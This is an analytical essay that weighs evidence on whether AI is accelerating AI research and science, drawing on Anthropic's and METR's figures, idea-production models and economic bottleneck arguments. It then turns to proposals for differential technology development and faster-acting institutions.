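Anthropic's other series, which is older and simpler, measures the share of lines of code merged into its codebase that the company can trace to Claude. That share was more than 80% by May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

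The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This increase and Claude's share of the code don't show how much human coding Claude has replaced. If Claude's true share were 87.5%, people would be writing as much code as they did in 2024, and Claude would be writing seven times that amount. Anthropic says that its engineers now mostly direct and review, but Claude's share would be the same if they didn't.

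Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer thought this would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic had been operating without the fixes, so they did not necessarily advance its research by four years of a person's work.

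In a March 2026 poll, 130 members of Anthropic's research teams estimated how their output compared with what they would have produced without AI on the same kinds of projects. The median estimate was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks that is somewhat too high, partly because METR has found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, OpenAI's agents still failed at most research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so the system must still need a good deal of direction.

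### Most of the code, a little more research

Suppose a research project used to take 100 days. AI now writes 90% of the code, which cuts the time people spend coding from 30 days to 4. They spend longer reviewing, because there is more code and they didn't write it.

| Step | Days without AI | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 30 | 4 |
| Reviewing code | 5 | 13 |
| Waiting for experiments to run | 35 | 35 |
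| Choosing experiments and interpreting results | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 82 |

Research is 1.22 times as fast as before. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly and nobody had to review it, the project would still take 65 days, so the gain could never exceed a factor of 1.54. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

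1 / (1 − p + p/s)

However large s becomes, the result stays below 1/(1 − p). Anthropic has already met this problem. Code review has become a bottleneck there, and staff now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Code review may become less of a bottleneck, because AI can do it too. Anthropic found that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website before they reached users.

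Now suppose that AI learns to do the remaining human work as well. Choosing and interpreting experiments falls from 30 days to 2, and reviewing from 13 days to 1. The project then takes 42 days, 35 of them spent waiting for experiments, and research is almost twice as fast as when AI did only the coding. AI still writes 90% of the code. Chan and colleagues warn that their metrics could show a lot of automation while one human task limits the pace of research, and then barely change when AI takes over that task and progress accelerates.

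It is hard to tell how close AI is to making those choices, but Anthropic's tests show large gains on work where the goal is fixed. The company asks new models to speed up the code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

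Judgement has improved more slowly. Anthropic selected 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone off course and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, rated the suggestions from the best model of November 2025 better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and those from Mythos Preview 64% of the time. The selection favoured the models. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

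Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to estimate how much Anthropic's researchers gained from its eightfold increase in code. Suppose they used to spend half their time on other work, and every piece of research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Then faster coding could at most double the amount of code they produce, since they would run out of time for everything else. Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much, so at least one assumption must be wrong. Perhaps extra code can replace some of the other work, in which case research may have sped up considerably. Or much of the extra code may be worth little. For example, a company might use it to test many more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and his conclusion.

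### Testing for a twofold speed-up

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the pace of research. Chan and colleagues quote it as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", or a compression factor of two in the terms used for other technologies.

METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. That seems to fall just short, but METR compared the company with its own recent past, after the general pace of AI had already risen in 2024. The ratio would probably be higher if the baseline were 2018–2024. Epoch's record of capabilities doesn't cover that whole baseline, because it starts in December 2021.

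A faster pace is also not enough to show that AI caused it. Automated coding can hardly explain the speed-up that Epoch dates to 2024, for example, because Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code until early 2025. More compute, more staff or a new training method could each raise the pace, and all of them may be doing so alongside AI.

Isolating that contribution requires an estimate of how fast research would have gone without AI. Staff estimates collected through surveys are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the report's staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility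 that AI research could speed up substantially before it is fully automated. METR notes in an updated version that the review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it did not cover Claude Mythos Preview.

Better access to companies' internal evidence has not settled whether AI research is speeding up. METR saw confidential evidence inside Anthropic for its October 2026 assessment, but much of what Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to read it. Anthropic said it had removed information that could help other developers move faster. If so, companies will often have the most reason to withhold the best evidence about acceleration.

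Even a confirmed twofold speed-up could be a one-time increase in pace from better tools. It would be a feedback loop only if the faster research produced AI that raised the pace again. Epoch's capability data can't yet show which is happening.

The theoretical arguments that Chan and colleagues cite also conflict. Eth and Davidson explore how improvements in software alone could make progress accelerate repeatedly. Erdil and Barnett argue that automating AI research would probably not speed up AI progress by itself. Whitfill and Wu argue that leading-edge experiments need both compute and researchers' thinking, so more of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. In the worked example, that shortage appears as the 35 days of waiting.

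Anthropic replies that breakthroughs are rare in AI, that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what fails and fixing it, and that Claude does this well. Even if Claude never acquires good research judgement, the company expects each person to direct far more work and progress to compound. That argument is plausible for tasks that AI completes reliably. But in the OpenAI data that Naam cites, agents still seem to fail at some short research tasks. As long as they do, people will have to check their work, which will limit how much research can speed up.

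### Milestones that researchers named

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 AI researchers what they expected to see on the way to automated research. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of the figures above existed.

Seventeen of the 25 described a similar path. First, AI makes researchers faster, mainly at coding, but people still limit how much gets done. Next, it handles parts of a project alone while people set the direction. Finally, it carries out whole cycles of research. One professor expected people to be the bottleneck by then and companies to try to remove them. By Anthropic's index, the company is somewhere around the second stage.

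Four researchers suggested tracking the length of tasks that AI can complete. They described a progression from software tasks of one or two hours to research projects of 40 hours or more. METR has since estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more, which is about the longest that METR's original tasks could measure.

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, including personal contacts and people who had written papers on self-improving AI, and 25 accepted. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the sample leans towards people who take the idea seriously, so that proportion may not hold for the field as a whole. The researchers disagreed about when full automation might come and what would follow it, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading companies.

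Many also doubted that outsiders would see the later milestones. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep their best research systems for internal use, and a fifth expected companies to release them. Twelve of the 25 mentioned the wish to keep an advantage over competitors, and ten mentioned scarce compute. One of them guessed that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries, which would make selling that compute to customers a poor use of it. Others said that companies can't hold products back because they need revenue to satisfy investors. If companies do keep their best systems internal, public benchmarks will show a speed-up only some time after the companies have begun to benefit from it.

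## A century of progress in a decade: the projection and its bottlenecks

If AI speeds up AI research, it may also speed up the rest of science. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse predict that it will fit a century of technological progress into ten years. Their 1925 thought experiment illustrates such a decade, but they base the prediction on estimates of how fast research effort will grow and how much faster technology would then improve.

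### How fast research effort could grow

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort as the number of remote human researchers needed to match the contribution of all the world's AI systems. When they wrote in early 2025, the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given result by about two-thirds a year. Together, these trends were equivalent to increasing training compute more than tenfold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that developers could use gains of that size to run an equally capable model with about a tenth of the compute a year later. Because the compute available for running models was also growing about 2.5-fold a year, AI research effort would grow about 25-fold a year (10 × 2.5).

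Human research effort grows by at most 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse say AI research effort grows 600 times faster, dividing its annual growth of 2,400% by 4%. Comparing logarithms instead, as for the compression factor, shows that AI research effort grows by the same factor in one year as human research effort does in 82 years at 4%.

This growth matters little until AI contributes a substantial share of all research. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably contribute as much as all human researchers within two decades, and perhaps much sooner. They base this partly on a test of PhD-level science questions, where in 18 months AI went from doing little better than guessing to beating experts. AI has done less well on real work, as the failures of OpenAI's agents on longer research tasks show. But if AI takes longer to match human researchers, the projected decade of progress would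 only start later, because it begins soon after AI reaches that point.

Research effort also has to keep growing after parity. MacAskill and Moorhouse give two scenarios for the following decade.

| Yearly growth after parity | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | none | 2-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Compute for running AI | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
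| AI research effort | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| Total increase over ten years | about 10 million-fold | about 100 trillion-fold |

In the conservative scenario, power shortages have stopped training runs from growing, and AI does not set off a feedback loop by improving its own software. (Elsewhere they put the conservative total at ten billion-fold, but fivefold growth for ten years gives ten million.)

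### Why ideas get harder to find

Multiplying research effort by ten million would multiply progress by less than that, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and people tend to find the easiest ideas first.

The best-known evidence comes from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which Clancy reviews. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, but the research effort behind each doubling has grown nearly twentyfold. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in crop yields, medicine, company performance and the productivity of the whole American economy.

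Some of the disagreement about this finding is over what counts as steady progress. Between 1980 and 2008, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant and corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre a year. As yields grew from 100 to about 150 bushels, the yearly gain fell from 1.5% to 1%. Bloom and colleagues would count that as ideas getting harder to find, because standard models of economic growth depend on constant percentage gains. Their critics reply that constant research still added a constant number of bushels each year.

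Other critics say that progress comes mainly from new technologies, such as cars replacing horses, and that studies of one technology miss this. The medical data are partial evidence against this objection, because saving an additional year of life took more and more research even as medicine moved from antibiotics to chemotherapy and gene therapy. Clancy finds few exceptions to this pattern, but he acknowledges that the cause may be changes in how institutions run research rather than a shortage of good ideas.

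MacAskill and Moorhouse put both kinds of diminishing returns into a standard equation, the idea production function:

growth rate of A = α·S^λ·A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, S is total research effort and α is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for duplication. The projection uses λ = 0.75, so 100 times as much research effort makes progress about 32 times as fast. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. The projection uses β = 2.4, so each time A doubles, the same research effort produces growth 5.3 times slower, and restoring the old pace takes about nine times as much effort. Both values come from Bloom and colleagues, though λ is largely an assumption because the two effects are hard to separate in historical data.

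In practice, A stands for productivity, the amount an economy produces from given capital and labour. If research effort grows by 4% a year, productivity growth settles at 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. At that rate, productivity grows by a factor of about 3.5 in a century.

### Why a century takes about 600 times the effort

To make a century of progress in ten years, productivity has to grow by 12.5% a year. Raising the pace tenfold at once requires S^0.75 to rise tenfold, so research effort has to increase by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5. Ideas then get harder to find ten times as fast as before. To keep up, research effort has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%. Over ten years, the total increase is

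21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620

This figure is rough. If the 40% growth compounded continuously instead of once a year, the total would rise to about 1,200. Research effort is also unlikely to jump 21.5-fold overnight. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if it grew steadily, it would have to roughly double every year, or grow about a thousandfold over the decade. All these totals are far below ten million. In their model, the conservative scenario produces more than 300 years of progress in the decade.

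The table applies the same method to other assumptions.

| Assumption | Initial jump in effort | Yearly growth after that | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.75, as above | 21.5-fold | 40% | 620-fold |
| λ = 1 (no duplication) | 10-fold | 40% | 290-fold |
| λ = 0.5 | 100-fold | 40% | 2,900-fold |
| Research effort normally grows by 3% a year | 21.5-fold | 30% | 300-fold |
| 50 years of progress in the decade | 8.5-fold | 20% | 53-fold |
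| 200 years of progress in the decade | 54-fold | 80% | 19,000-fold |
| Laboratories and equipment do not grow | 80-fold | 57% | 7,400-fold |

Changing β would not change any of these totals. If ideas get harder to find more quickly, each gain in the accelerated decade takes more effort, but an ordinary century also contains less progress. Duplication matters much more, though it may be a smaller problem for AI than for human researchers. Part of the apparent effect comes from less able people entering research as the profession grows, whereas copies of an AI system would all be equally able.

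The last row of the table addresses a gap in the historical evidence. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing all R&D spending, including spending on equipment, by researchers' wages. Their data therefore reflect thinking and physical inputs growing together, whereas AI would at first increase only the thinking. About 70% of R&D spending goes on labour, so MacAskill and Moorhouse give thinking a weight of 0.7 and physical inputs 0.3. With those weights and no growth in physical inputs, thinking has to increase about 7,400-fold. In their main argument, MacAskill and Moorhouse make a rougher allowance, assuming that physical limits raise the required increase tenfold, from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. Growth of about 2.5-fold a year, half the rate in their conservative scenario, would be enough for either figure.

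MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a less favourable equation, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. It assumes that AI systems first take over the work that can be done in parallel, until almost all the remaining work must be done one experiment at a time. Each further tenfold increase in effort then adds only a fixed amount to the pace of progress. A ten million-fold increase raises productivity growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, somewhat more than tenfold, but growth reaches that pace only at the end of the decade. If AI research effort grows steadily, productivity growth averages about 10.6%, and the decade produces about 70 years of progress. The equation also does not account for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that their case is no longer clear under this equation, but they still consider a century of progress in a decade more likely than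 not.

### Which sciences would speed up most

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains where researchers can make progress by reasoning or simulation, as in mathematics, computer science and computational biology. They expect smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development.

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar forecast for biology in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicts that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". Lockwood, who annotated the essay, quotes him as being open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one.

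Amodei agrees that intelligence helps less in particle physics, where physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. His optimism about medicine is harder to reconcile with MacAskill and Moorhouse's doubts about drug development. He points out that a small number of biologists make most of the major discoveries, often several each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. He also thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. This is partly right, since a trial of a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients. But a more effective drug doesn't shorten the wait for a side effect that takes five years to appear.

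Amodei's forecast also assumes that AI itself runs into limits. In a footnote, he says that AI will probably help to build better AI, but with less effect than people might imagine, because additional intelligence brings decreasing returns. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the essay seems to assume, without argument, that AI will stay only slightly smarter than the smartest humans for five to ten years.

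### Unbalanced growth and weak links

The main objection to these forecasts is that slow steps limit overall progress. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) illustrates this with an economy that produces only information and handicrafts. Productivity soars in information and hardly changes in handicrafts, so information becomes very cheap. Unless people buy so much more information that their total spending on it rises, handicrafts take up a growing share of the economy, and overall growth slows towards the rate in handicrafts. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. American farming is a familiar example. It was a major employer in 1900, but it became so productive that it shrank to less than 1% of GDP.

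Suppose a product requires two steps that each account for half its cost, and one step becomes 100 times faster and cheaper. If the product always needs both steps in the same proportion, its cost falls from 1 to 0.5 + 0.005, or 0.505. The same resources can now make 1.98 times as much. Making that step another 100 times faster and cheaper would raise this only to about 2.

The gain is larger if producers can use more of the fast step and less of the slow one. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily they can do this. It is zero if the two steps must be used in fixed proportions. If it is above one, the fast step can largely replace the slow one.

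| σ | Output from the same resources | Share of spending on the fast step afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 times | 1% |
| 0.3 | 2.5 times | 4% |
| 0.5 | 3.3 times | 9% |
| 1 | 10 times | 50% |
| 2 | 50 times | 99% |

The economist Charles Jones calls the slow steps "weak links". In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), he notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate. Jones accepts that AI will keep improving very rapidly, but expects it to add only modestly to growth in the medium term, a point emphasized in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026).

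Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate how much weak links matter. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. If AI made the tasks that software performs infinitely productive, GDP would rise by about 2% with σ at 0.5, and by less with their preferred value of 0.3. Making all cognitive work infinitely productive, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise GDP by 18%.

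That 18% excludes anything displaced workers would produce in other work. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive as the people already there, the output of those tasks would rise by half, and the total gain would be almost 80%. Many would need years of retraining, so the short-run effect would probably lie between the two figures.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth as machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. If machines improve as fast as they have in American business generally, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above their old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In this faster case, weak links delay explosive growth by decades, but incomes still become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always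 require people.

These figures depend on some weak data. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks businesses had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic". They used introspection to choose the rate at which people get better at their remaining tasks, 0.5% a year. They also warn that the numbers in their draft may change.

Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to economists' view that such bottlenecks are serious. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) cites 13% growth by 2040 as Jones's fastest scenario. It predicts at least 30%, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine.

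Weak links may also make some dangers arrive sooner. Jones points out that someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one link. An AI system that was superhuman at software but mediocre at everything else might add little to growth, yet still help a criminal hack the financial system.

### Whether the slowest field sets the pace

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress depends on the average pace across fields, not the pace of the slowest. If half of all fields sped up twentyfold and the other half did not speed up, the average would be 10.5 times the old pace. A decade could then contain a century of progress even if medicine and particle physics continued at their old pace.

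The reply would work if progress meant a list of discoveries, but MacAskill and Moorhouse's model measures progress by productivity, weighting each field by how much people spend on its products. They acknowledge in a note that, as Baumol argued, a sector can shrink as it becomes more productive, so its rapid gains count for less and less.

They also expect AI to ease the bottlenecks. If experiments were scarce and AI thinking abundant, laboratories could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work choosing and designing the best ones. AI could re-examine old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Investors would have strong reasons to build more laboratories, and robots could eventually run them. These changes would help most in fields such as materials science, where researchers can run many tests at once, and least in trials that have to follow patients for years.

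The most important assumption in the model is how easily thinking can replace physical work, which is measured by σ. MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply thinking and physical inputs together, which in effect sets σ at one, so enough thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. If σ were 0.5 and laboratories did not expand, even unlimited thinking would raise effective research effort only 3.3-fold and the pace of progress about 2.5-fold, too little for a century of progress in a decade. If σ were 0.75, progress could become up to 15 times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not estimate σ for research, so their model does not rule out 0.5.

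### Nordhaus's tests

Computing has advanced faster than the rest of the economy for about 80 years, so it is a natural test of whether one fast field can speed up overall growth. Nordhaus looked for signs that the United States was approaching a "singularity", which he defined as economic growth of more than 20% a year. In his model, this happens if computers and software can easily replace other inputs (σ above one). Even then, with σ at 1.25 and technology improving by 10% a year, growth takes about 70 years to explode. A long period of ordinary growth is therefore weak evidence that no explosion is coming, so Nordhaus looked for signs that would appear earlier.

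He first examined 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929 and found that those whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share. This mild form of Baumol's cost disease slowed consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. He then tested six signs of acceleration in production.

| Sign | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous (σ is close to 1) |
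| Productivity growth is rising | No; it peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | Yes, but a singularity is about 100 years away |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | No |
| Computers, software and similar assets form a rising share of capital | Yes, but a singularity is more than 100 years away |
| Unmeasured gains from computing show up in other industries | No |

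The two dates come from extending past trends until capital dominates the economy, so they reflect how slow those trends were and are not predictions. Although the study appeared in a journal in 2021, most of the data Nordhaus used in 2017 end by 2015, before today's AI.

In Jones and Tonetti's more recent data, capital's share of income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. At that pace it would reach 80%, the level at which growth passes 20% in Nordhaus's simulation, in about 2120. But watching capital's share can miss an acceleration. In one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth speeds up while capital's share stays almost constant, because people still earn a large share of income from the shrinking set of tasks that machines cannot do.

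American productivity growth may have started to rise. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimates that it was about 2.7% in 2025, against an average of 1.4% over the previous decade (Fortune, 2026). He thinks companies are beginning to benefit from their earlier investment in AI, but he wants to see several more periods of growth before calling it a trend. His caution is justified, because if productivity growth normally varies from year to year by as much as this 1.3-point rise, the formula used for solar prices requires four years of data to confirm it.

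*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, offers another explanation for rising output per hour. Compared with 2013–2019, output growth barely changed, while growth in labour input slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year. Output per hour would rise in the same way if firms were cutting surplus hours left over from an earlier downturn, even without new technology.

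Even a real rise in productivity growth could be temporary. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare three kinds of invention. Light bulbs made workers more productive, but growth returned to normal once every workplace had them. The electric dynamo had a longer-lasting effect because it led to further inventions, such as new factory layouts. The microscope made research itself more productive. Baily and colleagues think generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope, but they warn that economies have historically been slow to absorb such technologies.

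The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows Nordhaus's six signs. It uses set rules to decide whether each one shows evidence of a takeoff, and how strong it is, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable statistic afterwards. The lab cautions that even positive readings would not prove that explosive growth was coming.

### What AI has sped up so far

If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about which fields will speed up most, AI should affect mathematics well before it affects laboratory science. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 broadly fits this, although none of it measures the improvement rate of a whole science.

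*Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) describes 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026, written by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI says the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. For the checked proofs, mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and decide whether the result matters. If AI can write proofs faster than people can read them, reading becomes the bottleneck.

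AI has shown much less effect on laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory biology tasks with or without help from AI models. Both groups could use the internet. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and a combined analysis estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range for that estimate was 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial could have missed a substantial benefit. Because it tested mid-2025 models and people without training, it is also weak evidence of how much newer models would help experienced scientists.

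AI has transformed one step of drug development but barely changed others. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have needed about 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one year. But knowing a protein's shape is only an early step towards a drug. Experiments still give a finer picture of how other molecules attach to the protein, which is essential for drug design, and trials in patients take about as long as before. The long decline in drug approvals per dollar seems to have ended too early for AlphaFold to be the reason.

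In software, the gains from AI have shrunk at each stage between writing code and reaching users. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Under Amdahl's law, a 180% increase in coding speed would raise releases by 30% if coding made up about 36% of the work behind a release and nothing else became faster. Downloads did not rise correspondingly. Faster testing and review could increase releases but would not give users more time to try new programs.

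## Proposals to speed up defences and institutions

Even if bottlenecks prevent a century of progress in a decade, some fields will probably outpace the people who have to test and regulate their products and repair the damage. Governments could slow these fields down. They could also speed up the development of protective technologies and prepare institutions to act sooner.

### Why rules arrive late

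In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn introduced the term "cultural lag" for the delay between a change in one part of a society and the adjustment of another part that depends on it. One of his examples was industrial accidents. Dangerous machinery spread through American factories from about 1870, but injured workers still had to sue their employers under rules that suited workshops with hand tools. States began to pass lasting compensation laws only around 1910.

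The Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), makes it hard to write the earlier laws that Ogburn's example seems to call for. While a technology is new, governments could easily change its course, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse.

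The legal scholar Gary Marchant wrote in 2011 about the "pacing problem", the growing gap between technology and the law. He attributed it both to rules that assume technology stands still and to legislatures, agencies and courts that have become slower. If institutions are slowing down, the gap will grow even where technology advances at a steady pace. The slow development of American rules on screening DNA orders fits that explanation, since gene synthesis was not improving especially fast.

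### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Differential technology development means delaying risky technologies and advancing protective ones, so that protection comes first. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) applied the idea to biotechnology. He wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible. He was neutral about advances that help attackers and defenders equally, unless they came from countries "we identify as responsible". Rival governments would disagree about which countries those are.

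In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg explains why the order in which technologies arrive might matter more than a ban. He builds on Bostrom's conjecture that if science continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide. If so, a ban would only delay a technology, but the delay would be valuable if a defence arrived first. For example, Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If they had come earlier, they could have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas.

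*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs et al., 2022) turned the idea into a general framework. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), renames it. Both papers distinguish three kinds of technology that reduce risk, and Sandberg gives examples.

| Kind | How it reduces risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Modifies the risky technology | Locks against unauthorised use of nuclear weapons |
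| Defensive | Limits the harm without changing the basic technology | Seat belts and airbags |
| Substitute | Provides the same benefit with less risk | Solar power instead of fossil fuels |

To set priorities, a funder starts with one specific risk and looks for technologies that would reduce it. Sandberg favours those that act directly on the cause, build on something that already works, and spread easily. Neglected fields are promising because extra money makes more difference there, and he considers unglamorous work a good sign. He is wary of general-purpose technologies, whose effects are too varied to predict.

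Encryption is his clearest example. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the methods that most computers use to set up a secret key over the internet. Cryptographers have therefore developed replacements that run on ordinary computers but should withstand a quantum attack. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the deadline as an inequality. Data is at risk if

x + y > z

Here x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years it takes to switch to the new encryption, and z is the number of years until a quantum computer can break the old one. The secrecy period counts because an attacker can record messages now and decrypt them later. Suppose a hospital must protect its records for 20 years and needs five years to switch. If the quantum computer is 24 years away, the hospital is already a year late. Completing the switch in four years would help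 as much as a one-year delay in the quantum computer, but the hospital controls only how fast it switches.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain Ethereum, proposed a related approach in his late-2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He calls it d/acc, which stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", according to Haig's *Vitalik publishes one-year retrospective on d/acc manifesto*. It covers defences against physical attack, disease, cyberattack and misinformation.

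Buterin's first two adjectives set him apart from Bostrom, who listed surveillance among the technologies to pursue as vigorously as possible because it would help enforce regulation. A surveillance system might detect a bioweapon, but it would also give whoever ran it enormous power. Buterin prefers defences that people can use without relying on a central authority, such as better air filters.

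*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, a forum post, objects that the plan depends on inventors choosing to build only suitable technologies and on other people continuing to admire them for it, even though incentives often shape culture. The objection is strongest where a defence mostly benefits people who don't pay for it. Cleaner air in an office also protects the families of everyone who works there, but the filter company can't charge them. Buterin's January 2025 follow-up addressed part of this problem. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025), it discussed how to finance public goods and proposed legal liability for those who develop, deploy or use AI, and an emergency means of slowing AI down.

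### Institutions that can act sooner

Institutions could speed up too. In a forum post announcing their preprint, Sandbrink and colleagues saw merit in treating methods and institutional designs as technologies.

In 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a framework for the "anticipatory governance" of emerging technologies. Its five elements are guiding values, strategic intelligence, public and expert engagement, agile regulation, and international cooperation. Strategic intelligence includes the kind of scanning that FUSE and the Map of Science attempted. Agile regulation includes sandboxes, in which a regulator lets a few companies test products under supervision before it settles the rules.

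Scheduled reviews and expiry dates follow Collingridge's advice to keep decisions reversible. The EU's AI Act of 2024, for example, requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of high-risk and banned uses. But setting a date doesn't guarantee that anyone will reconsider the decision. The US Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire, then made 14 of them permanent. Officials can also miss a scheduled date, as they did with the DNA-screening rules.

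In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ask how society, not only regulators, could reduce the harm from an AI capability that has already spread. The cost of matching a given AI system falls quickly, so controlling a handful of developers works only for a while. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Twenty-nine organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3 by 2024.

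The framework traces how the use of AI leads to an initial harm and then to a wider impact, in order to find ways to stop each step from leading to the next.

| Intervention | Fraudulent emails | Election manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance: make misuse harder or costlier | Hide staff contact details | Make interference a crime |
| Defence: make misuse less likely to succeed | Warn staff of suspicious messages | Show where content came from |
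| Remedy: limit the damage afterwards | Plant false documents among the real ones | Investigate and, in extreme cases, rerun the election |

Bernardi and colleagues present these as illustrations and don't claim that any of them works. They point out that adaptation usually takes planning. For example, pedestrian deaths in Britain fell partly because pedestrians became more cautious and partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns.

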